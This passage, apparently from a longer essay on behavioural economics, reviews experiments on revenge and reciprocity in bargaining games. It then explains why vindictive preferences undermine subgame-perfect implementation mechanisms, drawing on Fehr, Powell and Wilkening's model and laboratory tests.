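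The pattern can also reverse. In *Toward an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity*, Al-Ubaydli, Gneezy and colleagues (2010) divided 144 people at George Mason University into groups of three managers and five workers. In each of 11 rounds, every manager hired one worker. The manager could give up 10 points so that the worker gained 15, or take 15 points from her. She could then spend 5 points to raise or lower his payoff by 20. The two unhired workers lost 25 points each.

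When the experimenters reshuffled workers' identities every round, workers punished 53 percent of the managers who took points and rewarded 51 percent of those who gave them, a difference that is not statistically significant. When workers kept their identities, so that managers could avoid the vengeful ones, workers punished only 34 percent and rewarded 84 percent. People evidently restrain themselves when revenge could lose them their next job, but a buyer and seller who will never meet again don't have that reason to hold back.

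### When competition sets the price

In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) ran an experiment with 1,090 participants to test whether a seller who receives almost nothing resents the same price equally when an auction sets it and when a powerful buyer dictates it.

The buyer starts with 90 points and two sellers start with 10 each. He must trade with one of them by transferring between 0 and 40 points to her. He can set the transfer himself, but then it always goes to the same seller. Or he can start a clock that raises the transfer from 0 by one point a second until a seller accepts. Afterwards the computer gives 5 extra points to a randomly chosen seller. She can keep them or use them to destroy the other players' points, at 0.1 points for each point destroyed.

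In the basic version, sellers destroyed an average of 15.17 of the buyer's points when he had set the transfer and 6.55 when he had used the clock. Higher transfers explain only part of the difference. They averaged 9.68 points with the clock and 4.32 without it, but for the same transfer, sellers still destroyed about 6.5 fewer of the buyer's points with the clock. They directed some of their anger at each other instead, destroying 2.93 of the other seller's points rather than 0.88. Total destruction for a given transfer was about 5 points lower with the clock.

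Neither fixed spite nor inequity aversion can explain why a seller punishes the buyer less after an auction, because once she knows the transfer, her payoffs and options are the same however it was set. The difference remained when a random device chose the method, so it does not depend on sellers sparing buyers because nicer ones choose the auction, an explanation Levine's model suggests. It also remained when Bartling and colleagues changed the game so that auctions produced lower transfers than buyers chose, which should have made an auction look less kind.

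They then tried three changes that they expected to narrow the gap. They gave both sellers an equal chance of receiving the transfer that the buyer set, let the seller refuse the transfer, and had the buyer choose the sequence of offers in the auction. None made a significant difference. The experiments thus rule out several explanations but don't establish which one is right.

The auction protects the buyer mainly when the price is low. In some versions its advantage disappeared at generous transfers, perhaps because sellers gave the buyer credit for generosity only if he had set the transfer himself. But even a buyer who cared only about money had no reason to avoid the auction, because he could not expect a higher profit from setting the transfer himself, after accounting for punishment.

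### Doubts about the evidence

Inequity aversion, the wish to narrow payoff gaps, probably accounts for some of the punishment, although it cannot explain the effects of dice, unused alternatives and auctions. In Dato and Friehe's data, a model that includes inequity aversion predicted the second players' choices much better than prevailing opinions about appropriate behaviour did.

They collected those opinions from a separate group of 65 people, who could earn money by giving the most common rating. These people rated rewards as the most appropriate response in every situation, even after an unkind choice and a bad outcome. This is some evidence against the suspicion that participants punish because they think the experimenter approves. The design of an experiment can still encourage punishment. Bartling and colleagues gave sellers spare points and made destruction cheap so that many would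 use the option. They draw their conclusions from the difference between the two methods, not from the amount of punishment.

Participants may also object to unequal offers because the money is a gift from the experimenter and neither player has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Proposers then typically offered about a third, and hardly any offered half. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that proposers who had earned the role in a quiz also made lower offers. However, *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants in which proposers who had earned their role did not offer less.

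Responders do not seem to refuse offers just because they have yet to understand the game. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, they refused 26 percent of offers, and experience had no significant effect on their behaviour. Some proposers seemed to learn from their mistakes, as 9 percent asked for less than half in the first two rounds and none did in the last two. Bartling and colleagues' sellers punished somewhat less as the 12 rounds went on, but the gap between the two methods did not shrink.

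Bolton and Ockenfels (2011), in *Does Laboratory Trading Mirror Behavior in Real World Markets?*, moved the bargaining to eBay. They recruited 400 students who already traded there, half of whom had completed at least 44 transactions. Each seller offered a certificate worth €20 to any buyer in the experiment and nothing to the seller. Sellers with only one possible buyer made 46 offers, most commonly of €10. Buyers left 11 unaccepted, including all four that asked for €18 or more. Three buyers who had received offers of €10 or less said they had missed the deadline. All the others who explained themselves said they had not wanted to bid because the offer was too low.

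When a seller faced nine possible buyers, competition drove the price above €19 in all 20 auctions. Even buyers who dislike inequality would bid the price up, since no single buyer can prevent an unequal outcome. By contrast, Bartling and colleagues' sellers could still punish the buyer after an auction, and often chose not to.

The eBay traders knew they were in an experiment and knew how much there was to share. Bolton and Ockenfels mention work by John List in which concern for others had less effect on sellers who did not know anyone was studying them. There are also signs of retaliation outside experiments. Bartling and colleagues cite research that links faulty tyres from a Bridgestone/Firestone plant to management's attempts to lower wages, and other research showing that police made fewer arrests after unfavourable pay arbitration. Such records cannot show whether the workers wanted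 revenge, had lost their motivation or hoped to strengthen their bargaining position.

### How much people will pay to do harm

The experiments differ in what it costs to destroy one unit of another person's payoff:

| Situation | Cost per unit destroyed | How many paid it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 20 percent | 0.25 | most responders |
| Manager takes points from a worker whose identity changes each round | 0.25 | workers in 53% of cases |
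| Manager takes points from a worker who keeps her identity | 0.25 | workers in 34% of cases |
| First player deliberately takes points | 0.33 | 55% of second players, at least once |
| Dice take points | 0.33 | 22% of second players, at least once |
| Buyer or auction sets a transfer | 0.10 | 75% of sellers, at least once in 12 rounds |

Dato and Friehe's game does not belong in this table because its second players could not choose to do nothing. Their least expensive option was to give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the first player's points, so even a selfish player had to punish.

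Roughly half of participants would pay a quarter or a third of a unit to destroy one unit after clear mistreatment. Far fewer would do so unprovoked; when the first player in the moonlighting game neither gave nor took points, at most a quarter of second players destroyed any of his. People also differ a great deal. In Bartling and colleagues' data, the method, the transfer and the round together explain about 6 percent of the variation in how much sellers punish the buyer, and adding a separate term for each seller raises this to 56 percent.

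Describing each person's willingness to pay for revenge with a single number is still a simplification. If the second player's willingness to pay were constant, she would destroy either nothing or as much as she could. But the median second player destroyed 9 points, half of the maximum, after the first player took 6. Her willingness to pay apparently fell as his lead shrank.

We know least about the people who would pay the most to retaliate, and a designer who wants to deter every retaliator has to worry about them. At least a quarter of the second players in the moonlighting game paid a third of a point per unit destroyed until the first player had nothing left, and some of them might have paid a higher price. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer of 40 percent costs 0.67 per unit destroyed, and hardly anyone does it. But an offer of 40 percent is not much of an insult, so a responder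 who accepts it might pay that price after worse treatment. If Levine's model is right, the fifth of people it classifies as spiteful would pay up to 0.9 per unit to hurt someone they knew to be as spiteful as themselves.

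## An arbitration mechanism and how retaliation breaks it

A contract that relies on fines can make revenge much cheaper than it was in the bargaining experiments. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied one such contract, the subgame-perfect implementation (SPI) mechanism, which economists had proposed to solve the hold-up problem.

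The idea goes back to *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988). In its simplest version, two people have to decide on a public project and share its cost. They know each other's preferences, but the planner doesn't. The first person reports his preferences, and the second either agrees or challenges the report by naming different preferences for him. After a challenge, he pays a large fine and chooses between two options. The planner picks the options so that someone with the reported preferences would take one and someone with the preferences named in the challenge would take the other. If he takes the option that fits the challenge, the second person receives a reward as large as the fine. If he takes the option that fits his report, she pays a fine of the same size. If she agrees with his report, they swap roles, and she reports her preferences for him to accept or challenge.

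Moore and Repullo's more general results rely on mechanisms in which everyone moves at the same time and can announce any whole number. They offered those mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic". The version with a report, a challenge and a choice looks much more like something two firms could write into a contract.

### The report, the challenge and the counter-offer

Take the seller who can make a good worth 260 with careful work or 120 with careless work. Only the value of the good is in dispute, so one report is enough. With the numbers that Fehr and colleagues used in their experiment, the mechanism works as follows:

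1. The buyer reports a value between 100 and 300. Each report has a price, which is 70 for a report of 100 and rises by 0.75 for each additional unit of reported value.
2. The seller accepts the report or challenges it. If she accepts, they trade at the price for that report, which is 190 for a report of 260.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and receives a counter-offer, which lets him buy the good for 5 more than the value he reported. If he accepts, the seller receives both the new price and his fine. If he refuses, they don't trade, the seller also pays a fine of 250, and a third party keeps both fines.

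The counter-offer tests the buyer's report, because a selfish buyer accepts it only if he has understated the good's value. Suppose the good is worth 260 to him. If he reports 240, the counter-offer lets him buy it for 245, which is 15 less than it is worth to him. If he truthfully reports 260, the counter-offer is 265, which is 5 more than it is worth to him.

These are the material payoffs when the good is worth 260. The seller's figures leave out the 120 she has already spent on careful work:

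| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports 260, no challenge** | 70 | 190 |
| **Reports 260, challenge, refuses** | −250 | −250 |
| **Reports 240, no challenge** | 85 | 175 |
| **Reports 240, challenge, accepts** | −235 | 495 |
| **Reports 240, challenge, refuses** | −250 | −250 |

We can solve the game backwards for selfish players. If the seller challenges the report of 240, the buyer accepts the counter-offer because losing 235 is better than losing 250. The seller foresees this and challenges, which gives her 495 instead of 175. The buyer foresees the challenge and reports 260, which gives him 70. If the seller challenged this honest report, the buyer would refuse the counter-offer and she would lose 250 instead of earning 190, so she accepts the report. She can therefore count on a price of 190 before she starts work, so she takes care.

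To state the general conditions, write v for the true value, r for the report, p(r) for the price that goes with it, c(r) for the counter-offer, and F_B and F_S for the buyer's and seller's fines. Selfish players tell the truth if three conditions hold:

- The counter-offer condition is that the buyer accepts a counter-offer after understating the value and refuses it otherwise. It holds if c(r) is above r but below the next higher value that the good could have.
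- The appropriate-challenge condition is that the seller challenges understatements and nothing else. She gains from a justified challenge if c(r) + F_B is greater than p(r), and she loses from an unjustified one if p(r) is greater than −F_S.
- The truth-telling condition is that the buyer prefers an honest report to any other. Understating never pays if c(r) + F_B is greater than p(v), and overstating only raises the price.

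The truth-telling condition is hardest to meet when the buyer reports 100 for a good worth 300. The counter-offer is then 105 and the honest price is 220, so the buyer's fine must exceed 115. The seller's fine could be zero, because she already loses the sale if she makes an unjustified challenge. Fehr and colleagues proved that a mechanism of this form can implement any price schedule in which the price never falls as the value rises. Selfish players never pay the fines, so a designer might as well make them large to be safe.

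This result depends on the parties acting in turn. If the buyer threatened to refuse any counter-offer and the seller believed him, she would let his lie pass. Moore and Repullo describe a Nash equilibrium of this kind in one of their examples. Subgame perfection excludes it because a selfish buyer who faced the counter-offer would accept it to save 15.

### Maskin and Tirole's challenge to incomplete contracts

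Many economic theories about ownership and authority begin with incomplete contracts. The people who write a contract cannot foresee or describe every situation that might matter, so it is important who has the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed out a tension in these theories. The people in them decide how much to invest by estimating each investment's likely return, so they must be able to forecast their payoffs even if they can't describe the products or events that will produce them.

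Maskin and Tirole argue that the parties could write a contract in terms of those payoffs. Suppose a buyer will need one unit of some good, but nobody yet knows which good. The contract can let the seller describe a good later and let the buyer accept it at a price equal to the value of the right good, or reject it and pay nothing. The seller then has an incentive to offer the right one. In more complicated cases, the parties agree in advance how to divide the gains for each possible combination of costs and benefits. Once they learn the actual costs and benefits, one party reports them, and the other can challenge the report under rules much like those above.

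Their irrelevance theorem gives conditions under which being unable to describe the future does not limit the payoffs a contract can achieve. The parties must be able to commit not to renegotiate, and the contract must give them equivalent payoffs in any two situations that differ only in ways that don't affect their preferences. This second condition can fail. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he didn't, and neither he nor his customer cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could reward effort directly. If nobody can foresee the colours, no mechanism can get the parties to reveal which one appeared, because the colour doesn't affect what they want. But Maskin and Tirole found that virtually all the models they knew in the incomplete-contract literature satisfied their conditions.

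If Maskin and Tirole are right, a theory that relies on indescribable goods or unverifiable values also has to explain why the parties didn't sign a contract with such a mechanism. Maskin and Tirole accepted that the costs of writing and enforcing contracts matter in practice, and did not conclude that real contracts are complete. They wanted a better account of how these costs matter.

The main objection was that the parties could renegotiate. After a refused counter-offer in the example, a good worth 260 goes to waste and 500 in fines goes to a third party. Both sides would gain by cancelling the contract and sharing what they saved. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, explain that this matters even if nobody ever reaches that point, because a punishment doesn't deter anyone who expects to negotiate it away. In Maskin and Tirole's mechanism, a liar might make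 a valid challenge fail in order to share the fine that would otherwise go to the third party.

Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could register their contract publicly and promise that whoever produced evidence of a second contract would be paid a large penalty. Each would then have a reason to inform on the other. They also showed that random fines could solve the problem if the parties were risk-averse. Oliver Hart and John Moore answered Maskin and Tirole's critique in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. Moore was also writing with Maskin on renegotiation at the time. Their joint paper notes the disagreement and assumes that parties cannot commit themselves.

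Retaliation, like renegotiation, threatens the mechanism when the buyer responds to the counter-offer. With renegotiation, he refuses it because he expects to avoid the cost of refusing, but a buyer who wants revenge may refuse even if he has to bear the whole cost.

### Measuring a grievance

Fehr and colleagues leave the mechanism as it is and change what the players want. At each point in the game, player i chooses the action that maximizes

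U_i = π_i − ψ_i·λ_i·π_j

where π_i is the player's own expected material payoff and π_j is the other player's. The retaliatory type ψ_i is a fixed trait. It measures the most a fully aggrieved player would pay to destroy one unit of the other's payoff. The aggrievement λ_i varies between 0 and 1 during the game:

λ_i = (reference payoff − payoff the other intends) / (reference payoff − worst payoff the other could cause)

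If the other player intends to give at least the reference payoff, λ_i is 0. In this model, people take revenge for unkindness but don't reward kindness.

The reference payoff is what a player would get from trading at the price the contract was supposed to produce. When the good is worth 260, that is 70 for the buyer and 190 for the seller. Fehr and colleagues justify this choice with research suggesting that a contract shapes what people expect to receive. Both players know what the designer was trying to achieve, so they plausibly feel cheated if they get less.

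The buyer infers the seller's intentions from what he believes she will do and what he believes she expects him to do. In equilibrium these beliefs are correct, and each action is the player's best choice at that moment, given how both will play afterwards. This adapts the sequential reciprocity equilibrium that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) defined in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*. In their model, resentment grows with the money at stake. Here λ is a ratio, so multiplying every price, value and fine by ten would leave the predictions unchanged. The players also know each other's retaliatory types, which is a strong assumption for two people who have just met.

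Suppose the seller challenges the report of 240. She has no more moves, so the payoff the buyer expects is also the lowest she can now give him. The numerator and denominator are equal, so λ is 1. He is as aggrieved as the model allows, even though he lied and could have had his 70 by telling the truth.

The result doesn't depend much on whether a person caught lying feels less entitled to revenge, because revenge costs so little.

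### The price of revenge for each side

If the buyer accepts the counter-offer after the challenge, his utility is −235 − 495ψ. If he refuses, it is −250 + 250ψ, because the seller's payoff is then −250 and he benefits from her loss. Refusing is better if

745ψ > 15

or if ψ exceeds about 0.02. He gives up 15 by refusing and costs the seller 745, since she loses the 495 she would have received and pays 250 as well. A buyer who felt only a tenth of the maximum grievance would still refuse if his ψ were above 0.2. By comparison, many responders in the ultimatum game pay 0.25 for each unit they destroy when they refuse an offer of 20 percent.

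Now suppose the seller knows that the buyer will refuse. She could still challenge him out of anger, and she is also fully aggrieved. If she challenges, the buyer's refusal gives her the worst payoff he can cause. If she doesn't, she loses only 15 compared with the honest price, but he has no further way to hurt her, so this small loss also counts as the worst he can do. Her utility is −250 + 250ψ from challenging and 175 − 85ψ from letting the lie pass. She challenges if

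335ψ > 425

or if ψ exceeds about 1.27. She would have to be willing to give up more than one unit of her own money to destroy one unit of his, which Fehr and colleagues say experimenters rarely observe.

For a true value v and a lower report r, the two cutoffs are:

Buyer: (v − c(r)) / (c(r) + F_B + F_S)

Seller: (p(r) + F_S) / (v − p(r) + F_B)

In the seller's worked example, Fehr and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign before the 175 in the denominator, but its result, 85/67, follows from the minus sign in the general formula.

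The cutoffs differ so much because of when each side pays. When the buyer decides whether to take revenge, he has already been fined 250. He loses that money whether he accepts or refuses, so it isn't a cost of revenge. Fehr and colleagues note that the seller can still avoid her fine by not challenging. Her revenge costs her the 250 fine plus the 175 she would have received from the sale. Per unit destroyed, she pays about 63 times as much as he does.

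Larger lies are somewhat easier to deter. With the same fines and a good worth 260, the cutoffs are:

| Report | Price if unchallenged | Buyer refuses the counter-offer if ψ exceeds | Seller challenges despite certain refusal if ψ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 175 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| 200 | 145 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 160 | 115 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 120 | 85 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Changing the counter-offer cannot do much about small lies. The counter-offer has to be higher than the reported value, or honest buyers would accept it too. A liar who refuses it therefore always gives up less than the amount of his lie, so a buyer who understates the value by 20 loses less than 20 by refusing.

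Changing the fines doesn't help much either. With both fines at 1,000, the buyer would refuse the counter-offer after a report of 240 if his ψ exceeded 0.007, and the seller's cutoff would be 1.08. With fines of 120, just enough to keep selfish buyers honest, the cutoffs would be 0.03 and 1.44. As long as the fines are equal, the seller's cutoff for this lie stays above 1, because letting the lie pass earns her 175 and leaves the buyer only 85.

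### What happens to prices and effort

If the buyer's ψ is below 0.02, he would accept any counter-offer that followed a lie. The seller would therefore challenge a lie, so he tells the truth. If his ψ is above 0.02 and the seller's is below 1.27, the model has no equilibrium in which he always tells the truth about a good worth 260. He could report 240, and she wouldn't dare to challenge him because his threat to refuse the counter-offer is now credible, like the artist's threat to burn her portrait. Subgame perfection ruled out this threat for a selfish buyer.

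How much the buyer can understate the value depends on his type. Suppose both players have a ψ of 0.25. He can then report 120 for a good worth 260, because he would refuse the counter-offer and the seller would challenge him anyway only if her ψ were above 0.79. She would get 85 for work that cost her 120. If she works carelessly instead, the good is worth 120, and he can report 100 and pay 70. She then earns 40 and he earns 50, which is what selfish players would get without the mechanism, so in the model an ordinary taste for revenge fully restores the hold-up problem.

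A very vindictive seller can prevent this. If her ψ is above 1.27, she challenges even the smallest lie, although she knows it will cost her 425. A buyer with a ψ between 0.02 and 0.73 then tells the truth, since a lie would provoke a challenge and leave him worse off.

A buyer whose ψ is above 0.73 might start a fight anyway. Telling the truth gives him 70 and the seller 190, while a lie followed by a challenge and a refusal leaves each with −250, so the fight costs him 320 and her 440. If he expects a peaceful trade, he has no grievance and tells the truth. If he is sure they will fight, he is fully aggrieved from the start and will pay the 320 if his ψ is above 320/440, or about 0.73. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the model has several equilibria. This case is probably uncommon in practice because it requires an unusual kind of seller.

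The model also has trouble explaining why a seller would ever challenge a small lie. If she knows the buyer will refuse, she doesn't challenge, and if she knows he will accept, he doesn't lie. In the laboratory, sellers challenged about a fifth of small lies. Fehr and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium if players don't know each other's types, because the seller then has to guess whether the buyer will take revenge and sometimes guesses wrong.

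### When the mechanism must fail

The argument so far has used one set of prices and fines, but Fehr and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers any price schedule that varies with the value of the good and any SPI mechanism that implements it among selfish players. For each such schedule and mechanism, there is a population in which buyers and sellers have the same distribution of retaliatory types and in every equilibrium the buyer sometimes misreports the value.

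The proposition requires both sides to have the same distribution, so it shows that the mechanism can fail even if vindictive people are equally likely to be buyers or sellers. Without this requirement, it would be easy to break the mechanism by assuming that all buyers were vengeful and all sellers meek.

The proof compares the two cutoffs for a lie that would lower the price. If the buyer's cutoff is lower than the seller's, the population can consist of identical people whose ψ lies between the two cutoffs. If everyone in the example had a ψ of 0.3, every buyer would refuse a counter-offer after a small lie, and no seller would challenge such a lie.

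If the buyer's cutoff is higher than the seller's for every such lie, a population of identical people might not break the mechanism. Suppose the good can be worth only 100 or 300, the prices and the buyer's fine are as before, and the seller pays no fine. After falsely reporting 100, the buyer refuses the counter-offer if his ψ is above 0.55, but the seller challenges, even if she is certain he will refuse, if her ψ is above 0.15. Anyone vindictive enough to refuse as a buyer would therefore also challenge as a seller. This is why the proof uses a mixed population, where half the people are selfish and half have a ψ above the buyer's cutoff, such as 0.6. A quarter of all pairs then have a vindictive buyer and a selfish seller, and in those pairs the buyer lies when the good is worth 300.

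Proposition 1 starts with a mechanism and then finds a population that breaks it. A designer usually has to find a mechanism for a given population, which the proposition doesn't rule out. In the example, the good is worth either 120 or 260, so the designer could allow only those two reports. The buyer could then no longer tell a small lie, because he would have to report 120 to get the lower price, and he would refuse the counter-offer only if his ψ exceeded 0.22. With the same fines, this version would work if nobody's ψ were above 0.2. But the bargaining experiments suggest that many people are more vindictive than that, and the restriction helps little if the good can have many different values.

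The proposition also does not show that every other kind of mechanism must fail. Fehr and colleagues leave open whether some class of mechanisms could implement every price schedule when players are selfish and still work no matter how vindictive the participants are. They think Bierbrauer and Netzer's work suggests the answer is yes for a narrower class of prices, though those prices cannot reward some important kinds of investment.

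## Laboratory tests of the arbitration mechanism

Fehr and colleagues ran the mechanism in the laboratory with the prices, counter-offers and fines of 250 described above. In each round, the seller chose either careless work, which produced a good worth 120, or careful work, which produced a good worth 260, and the buyer reported a value in steps of 20. There were 46 pairs, and everyone met a new partner each round.

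For the first ten rounds, the participants had to use the mechanism. In the next ten, either side could dismiss it before the seller started work. If either did, the buyer's report set the price, and the seller could not challenge it.

### Small lies and refused counter-offers

Behaviour differed at every stage from the prediction for selfish players. Sellers worked carefully in only 260 of 460 cases. Buyers often told small lies, reporting 200, 220 or 240 for the good worth 260, or 100 for the good worth 120. They did so in 54 percent of cases after careful work and 61 percent after careless work. Sellers challenged about a quarter of these lies, and only 18 percent of the reports of 240.

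When sellers challenged a small lie, buyers refused 56 of the 64 counter-offers. When the seller had worked carefully, buyers refused 94 percent, though accepting would have saved them between 15 and 55.

A refusal after careful work leaves the pair with a joint loss of 620, from the two fines and the 120 spent on the work. That is 710 less than the 90 they could have had without the mechanism. An honest trade in a carefully made good gains them only 50 over that 90, so it takes about 14 such trades to make up for one refusal. On average, pairs in the experiment earned less than 90. When they were free to dismiss the mechanism, buyers did so 58 percent of the time and sellers 16 percent.

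### What the players expected

In every round, Fehr and colleagues also asked participants whether the other side would never, probably not, probably or always act in a given way. When the work had been careful, 82 percent of buyers thought a seller would never or probably not challenge a report of 240. Of the sellers who faced a small lie after careful work, 72 percent thought the buyer would never or probably not accept the counter-offer.

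Buyers and sellers both acted on these beliefs. Buyers who thought a challenge likely were 40 percentage points less likely to tell a small lie than buyers who thought a challenge would never come. Sellers who thought the buyer likely to accept were 60 percentage points more likely to challenge than sellers who thought he never would.

The sellers' caution made financial sense. A seller can expect to gain from challenging a report of 240 only if the buyer is at least 57 percent likely to accept the counter-offer, and after careful work buyers accepted about 6 percent of the time.

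The buyers' lies are harder to explain as a way of making money. Reporting 240 instead of 260 saves a buyer 15, but a challenge leaves him more than 300 worse off. Assuming sellers never challenged honest reports, the lie would be profitable only if the chance of a challenge were below about 5 percent. At the actual rate of 18 percent, a buyer could expect to earn about 25 by reporting 240 and 70 by telling the truth. Fehr and colleagues say that buyers correctly predicted the sellers' reluctance to challenge. This is true, but a buyer who answered "unlikely" may have had 2 percent in mind or 20. Some buyers may also have thought honesty was risky, since a third did not rule out a challenge to an honest report after careful work.

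### Changing the prices and the fine

Fehr and colleagues then tried to repair the mechanism with a High-Benefits variant, which lowered the price for every report by 20 and left the counter-offers and fines unchanged. The discount applies only if the seller doesn't challenge, so it is worth more to buyers whom sellers seldom challenge. If sellers challenged half of all lies and no honest reports, the discount would be worth 20 to an honest buyer and an average of 10 to a liar.

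Small lies fell to 16 percent after careful work, and the share of sellers who worked carefully rose to 75 percent. Both the discount and sellers' much greater willingness to challenge contributed to these changes. Sellers now challenged 58 percent of reports of 240. Buyers still refused 80 percent of the counter-offers after a small lie about careful work and 75 percent after one about careless work. Pairs lost an average of 7.9 per round in the first five rounds but earned an average of 97.9 in the next five, slightly more than the 90 available without the mechanism.

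Buyers now began to overstate the good's value, doing so in 38 percent of cases after careful work. Overstating the value by 20 raises the price by 15, so a selfish buyer would do it only to avoid a challenge. Buyers did seem to fear challenges. Only 39 percent thought that a seller would never challenge an honest report after careful work, compared with 66 percent in the main experiment. In fact, sellers challenged one of 90 such reports. Fehr and colleagues suggest that buyers expected sellers to resent the new division, which gave the buyer 90 and the seller 50 after an honest report. Buyers do not seem to have been acting generously, because they overstated the value in only 2 of 171 cases when the mechanism was off.

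These overstatements help explain why buyers dismissed the mechanism 65 percent of the time and sellers 3 percent. Pairs who kept it earned 108.8 together, compared with 95.0 for pairs who didn't, but sellers' earnings rose by more than the total did. Buyers earned 71 with the mechanism and about 77 without it.

The Low-Fine variant combined these lower prices with a fine of 80 instead of 250. Fehr and colleagues reasoned that a smaller fine might make a challenge feel less hostile, and it would also reduce the damage a buyer could do by refusing. Sellers challenged every small lie about careful work. Buyers refused 9 of the 16 counter-offers that followed, and 7 of the 9 made after careless work. The overall refusal rate of 64 percent was lower than the 79 percent in the High-Benefits variant, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

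The smaller fine also made the largest possible lie attractive. In 41 percent of cases after careful work, buyers reported 100 for a good worth 260. They expected a challenge, and sellers always challenged. The buyer then almost always accepted the counter-offer of 105, paid the fine of 80 and kept 75. An honest buyer would get 90, or lose 80 if the seller challenged him and he refused the counter-offer. The largest lie therefore gives a buyer higher expected earnings if he thinks the chance of an unjustified challenge is above 9 percent, and a cautious buyer should prefer it at an even lower chance. Fehr and colleagues separately offered participants an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Buyers who turned the gamble down told the largest lie 64 times and the truth 34 times, while those who accepted it told the largest lie once and the truth 12 times.

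Fehr and colleagues ran the No-False-Challenge variant to find out how much the fear of unjustified challenges mattered. It was the same as High-Benefits except that the seller could not challenge an honest report. No real contract could include this rule, since a court would have to know the true value to enforce it, but the laboratory computer had that value on record. After careful work, overstatements disappeared and more buyers told the truth. Sellers still challenged 59 percent of small lies, the same as before, and buyers refused 87 percent of the counter-offers. The fear of unjustified challenges thus explains the overstatements but not the refusals. Removing that fear also did little for the mechanism's popularity, as one side or the other dismissed it in 58 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent under High-Benefits.

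### Could the refusals be mistakes?

People make more mistakes when mistakes cost them little, and refusing a counter-offer after a report of 240 costs the buyer only 15. If sellers expect such mistakes, they will hesitate to challenge, and buyers who notice this will lie. Random error could therefore start the whole pattern without any wish for revenge. Economists often model such errors with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

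Fehr and colleagues point out that this model cannot produce enough refusals. It assumes that players choose the better of two actions more often than the worse one, so a buyer who cares only about money must accept at least half the time. But after careful work, buyers refused 94 percent of the counter-offers that followed small lies. Fehr and colleagues add in their 2014 paper that a buyer prone to random mistakes would also accept counter-offers after telling the truth, when he ought to refuse them. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead do no better, because a buyer facing a counter-offer only has to compare two sums of money and doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do.

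Participants may still have misunderstood the game, so Fehr and colleagues gave another 80 people much more training. The instructions explained the other side's financial incentives as well as the participant's own. Sellers read, for example, that a buyer who had lied would make more money by accepting the counter-offer. Everyone then played six practice rounds, three of them for money, against a computer that acted like a selfish player.

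Trained sellers worked carefully in 78 percent of cases. Small lies after careful work fell to 19 percent, and sellers challenged 72 percent of them. But pairs earned an average of only 54.5 per round, falling from 62.0 in the first five rounds to 47.0 in the next five.

Fehr and colleagues conclude that training did not reduce retaliation, but their counts are less clear. When the good was worth 260, trained buyers refused 15 of 20 counter-offers after reporting 240, but only 5 of 10 after reporting 220 and 3 of 12 after reporting 200. Overall, they refused 55 percent of counter-offers after small lies about careful work, compared with 94 percent in the main experiment. Some of the original refusals may therefore have come from confusion. The rate may also have fallen because the training suggested to buyers that accepting was the correct move, or because sellers challenged more readily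 and so more buyers who were less inclined to retaliate reached the counter-offer. Random error still cannot account for 15 refusals out of 20, though the sample is small.

Here are the main experiment and the three variants with enforceable rules. The middle three rows refer to careful work:

| | Main | High-Benefits | Low-Fine | Intense training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers who worked carefully** | 57% | 75% | 79% | 78% |
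| **Buyers who told a small lie** | 54% | 16% | 10% | 19% |
| **Small lies that sellers challenged** | 26% | 67% | 100% | 72% |
| **Counter-offers refused after small lies** | 94% | 80% | 56% | 55% |
| **Buyers who dismissed the mechanism** | 58% | 65% | 64% | 57% |
| **Sellers who dismissed the mechanism** | 16% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

### When revenge is expensive

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a similar mechanism but made revenge expensive, to see whether the mechanism would work if people didn't retaliate.

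In their experiment, the seller makes no effort. Chance determines whether the good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and he reports one of these values. If the seller doesn't challenge his report, he pays half the reported value. If she does, he pays a fine of 25 and receives a counter-offer, again priced at 5 more than his report. If a buyer who reported 20 for a good worth 70 accepts the counter-offer, he ends up with 20 and the seller with 50. If he refuses, each ends up with a loss of 25. Refusing costs him 45 and her 75, so he pays 0.60 for each unit she loses. In the main experiment above, this price was 0.02 after a report of 240.

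The last two stages worked almost as the theory for selfish players predicts. Sellers challenged 93 percent of lies and only 4 percent of honest reports of 70. Buyers accepted more than 90 percent of the counter-offers that followed lies and refused all those that followed honest reports. Yet buyers lied about the good worth 70 in 31 percent of cases. The rate fell only to about a quarter in the last four of the ten rounds, and 11 percent of buyers lied every time.

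Aghion and colleagues trace these lies to a fear of irrational sellers. A buyer who honestly reports 70 earns 35 if all goes well and loses 25 if the seller challenges. A buyer who lies is sure of at least 20, because he can accept the counter-offer. In a follow-up experiment with 90 people, they paid participants for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. The first two rows below give the average estimates and the actual rates, and the last two give the payoffs these imply for a buyer whose good is worth 70:

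| | As buyers believed | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers challenge an honest report** | 30% | 9% |
| **Sellers challenge a lie** | 59% | 85% |
| **Expected payoff from honesty** | 17 | 30 |
| **Expected payoff from lying** | 37 | 26 |

Honesty was slightly more profitable than lying, but most buyers believed the opposite. Even among honest reports, 73 percent came from buyers whose own estimates implied that lying would pay better. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the mechanism's incentives. The estimates may exaggerate the buyers' pessimism, because errors tend to push the average estimate towards the middle when the true rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

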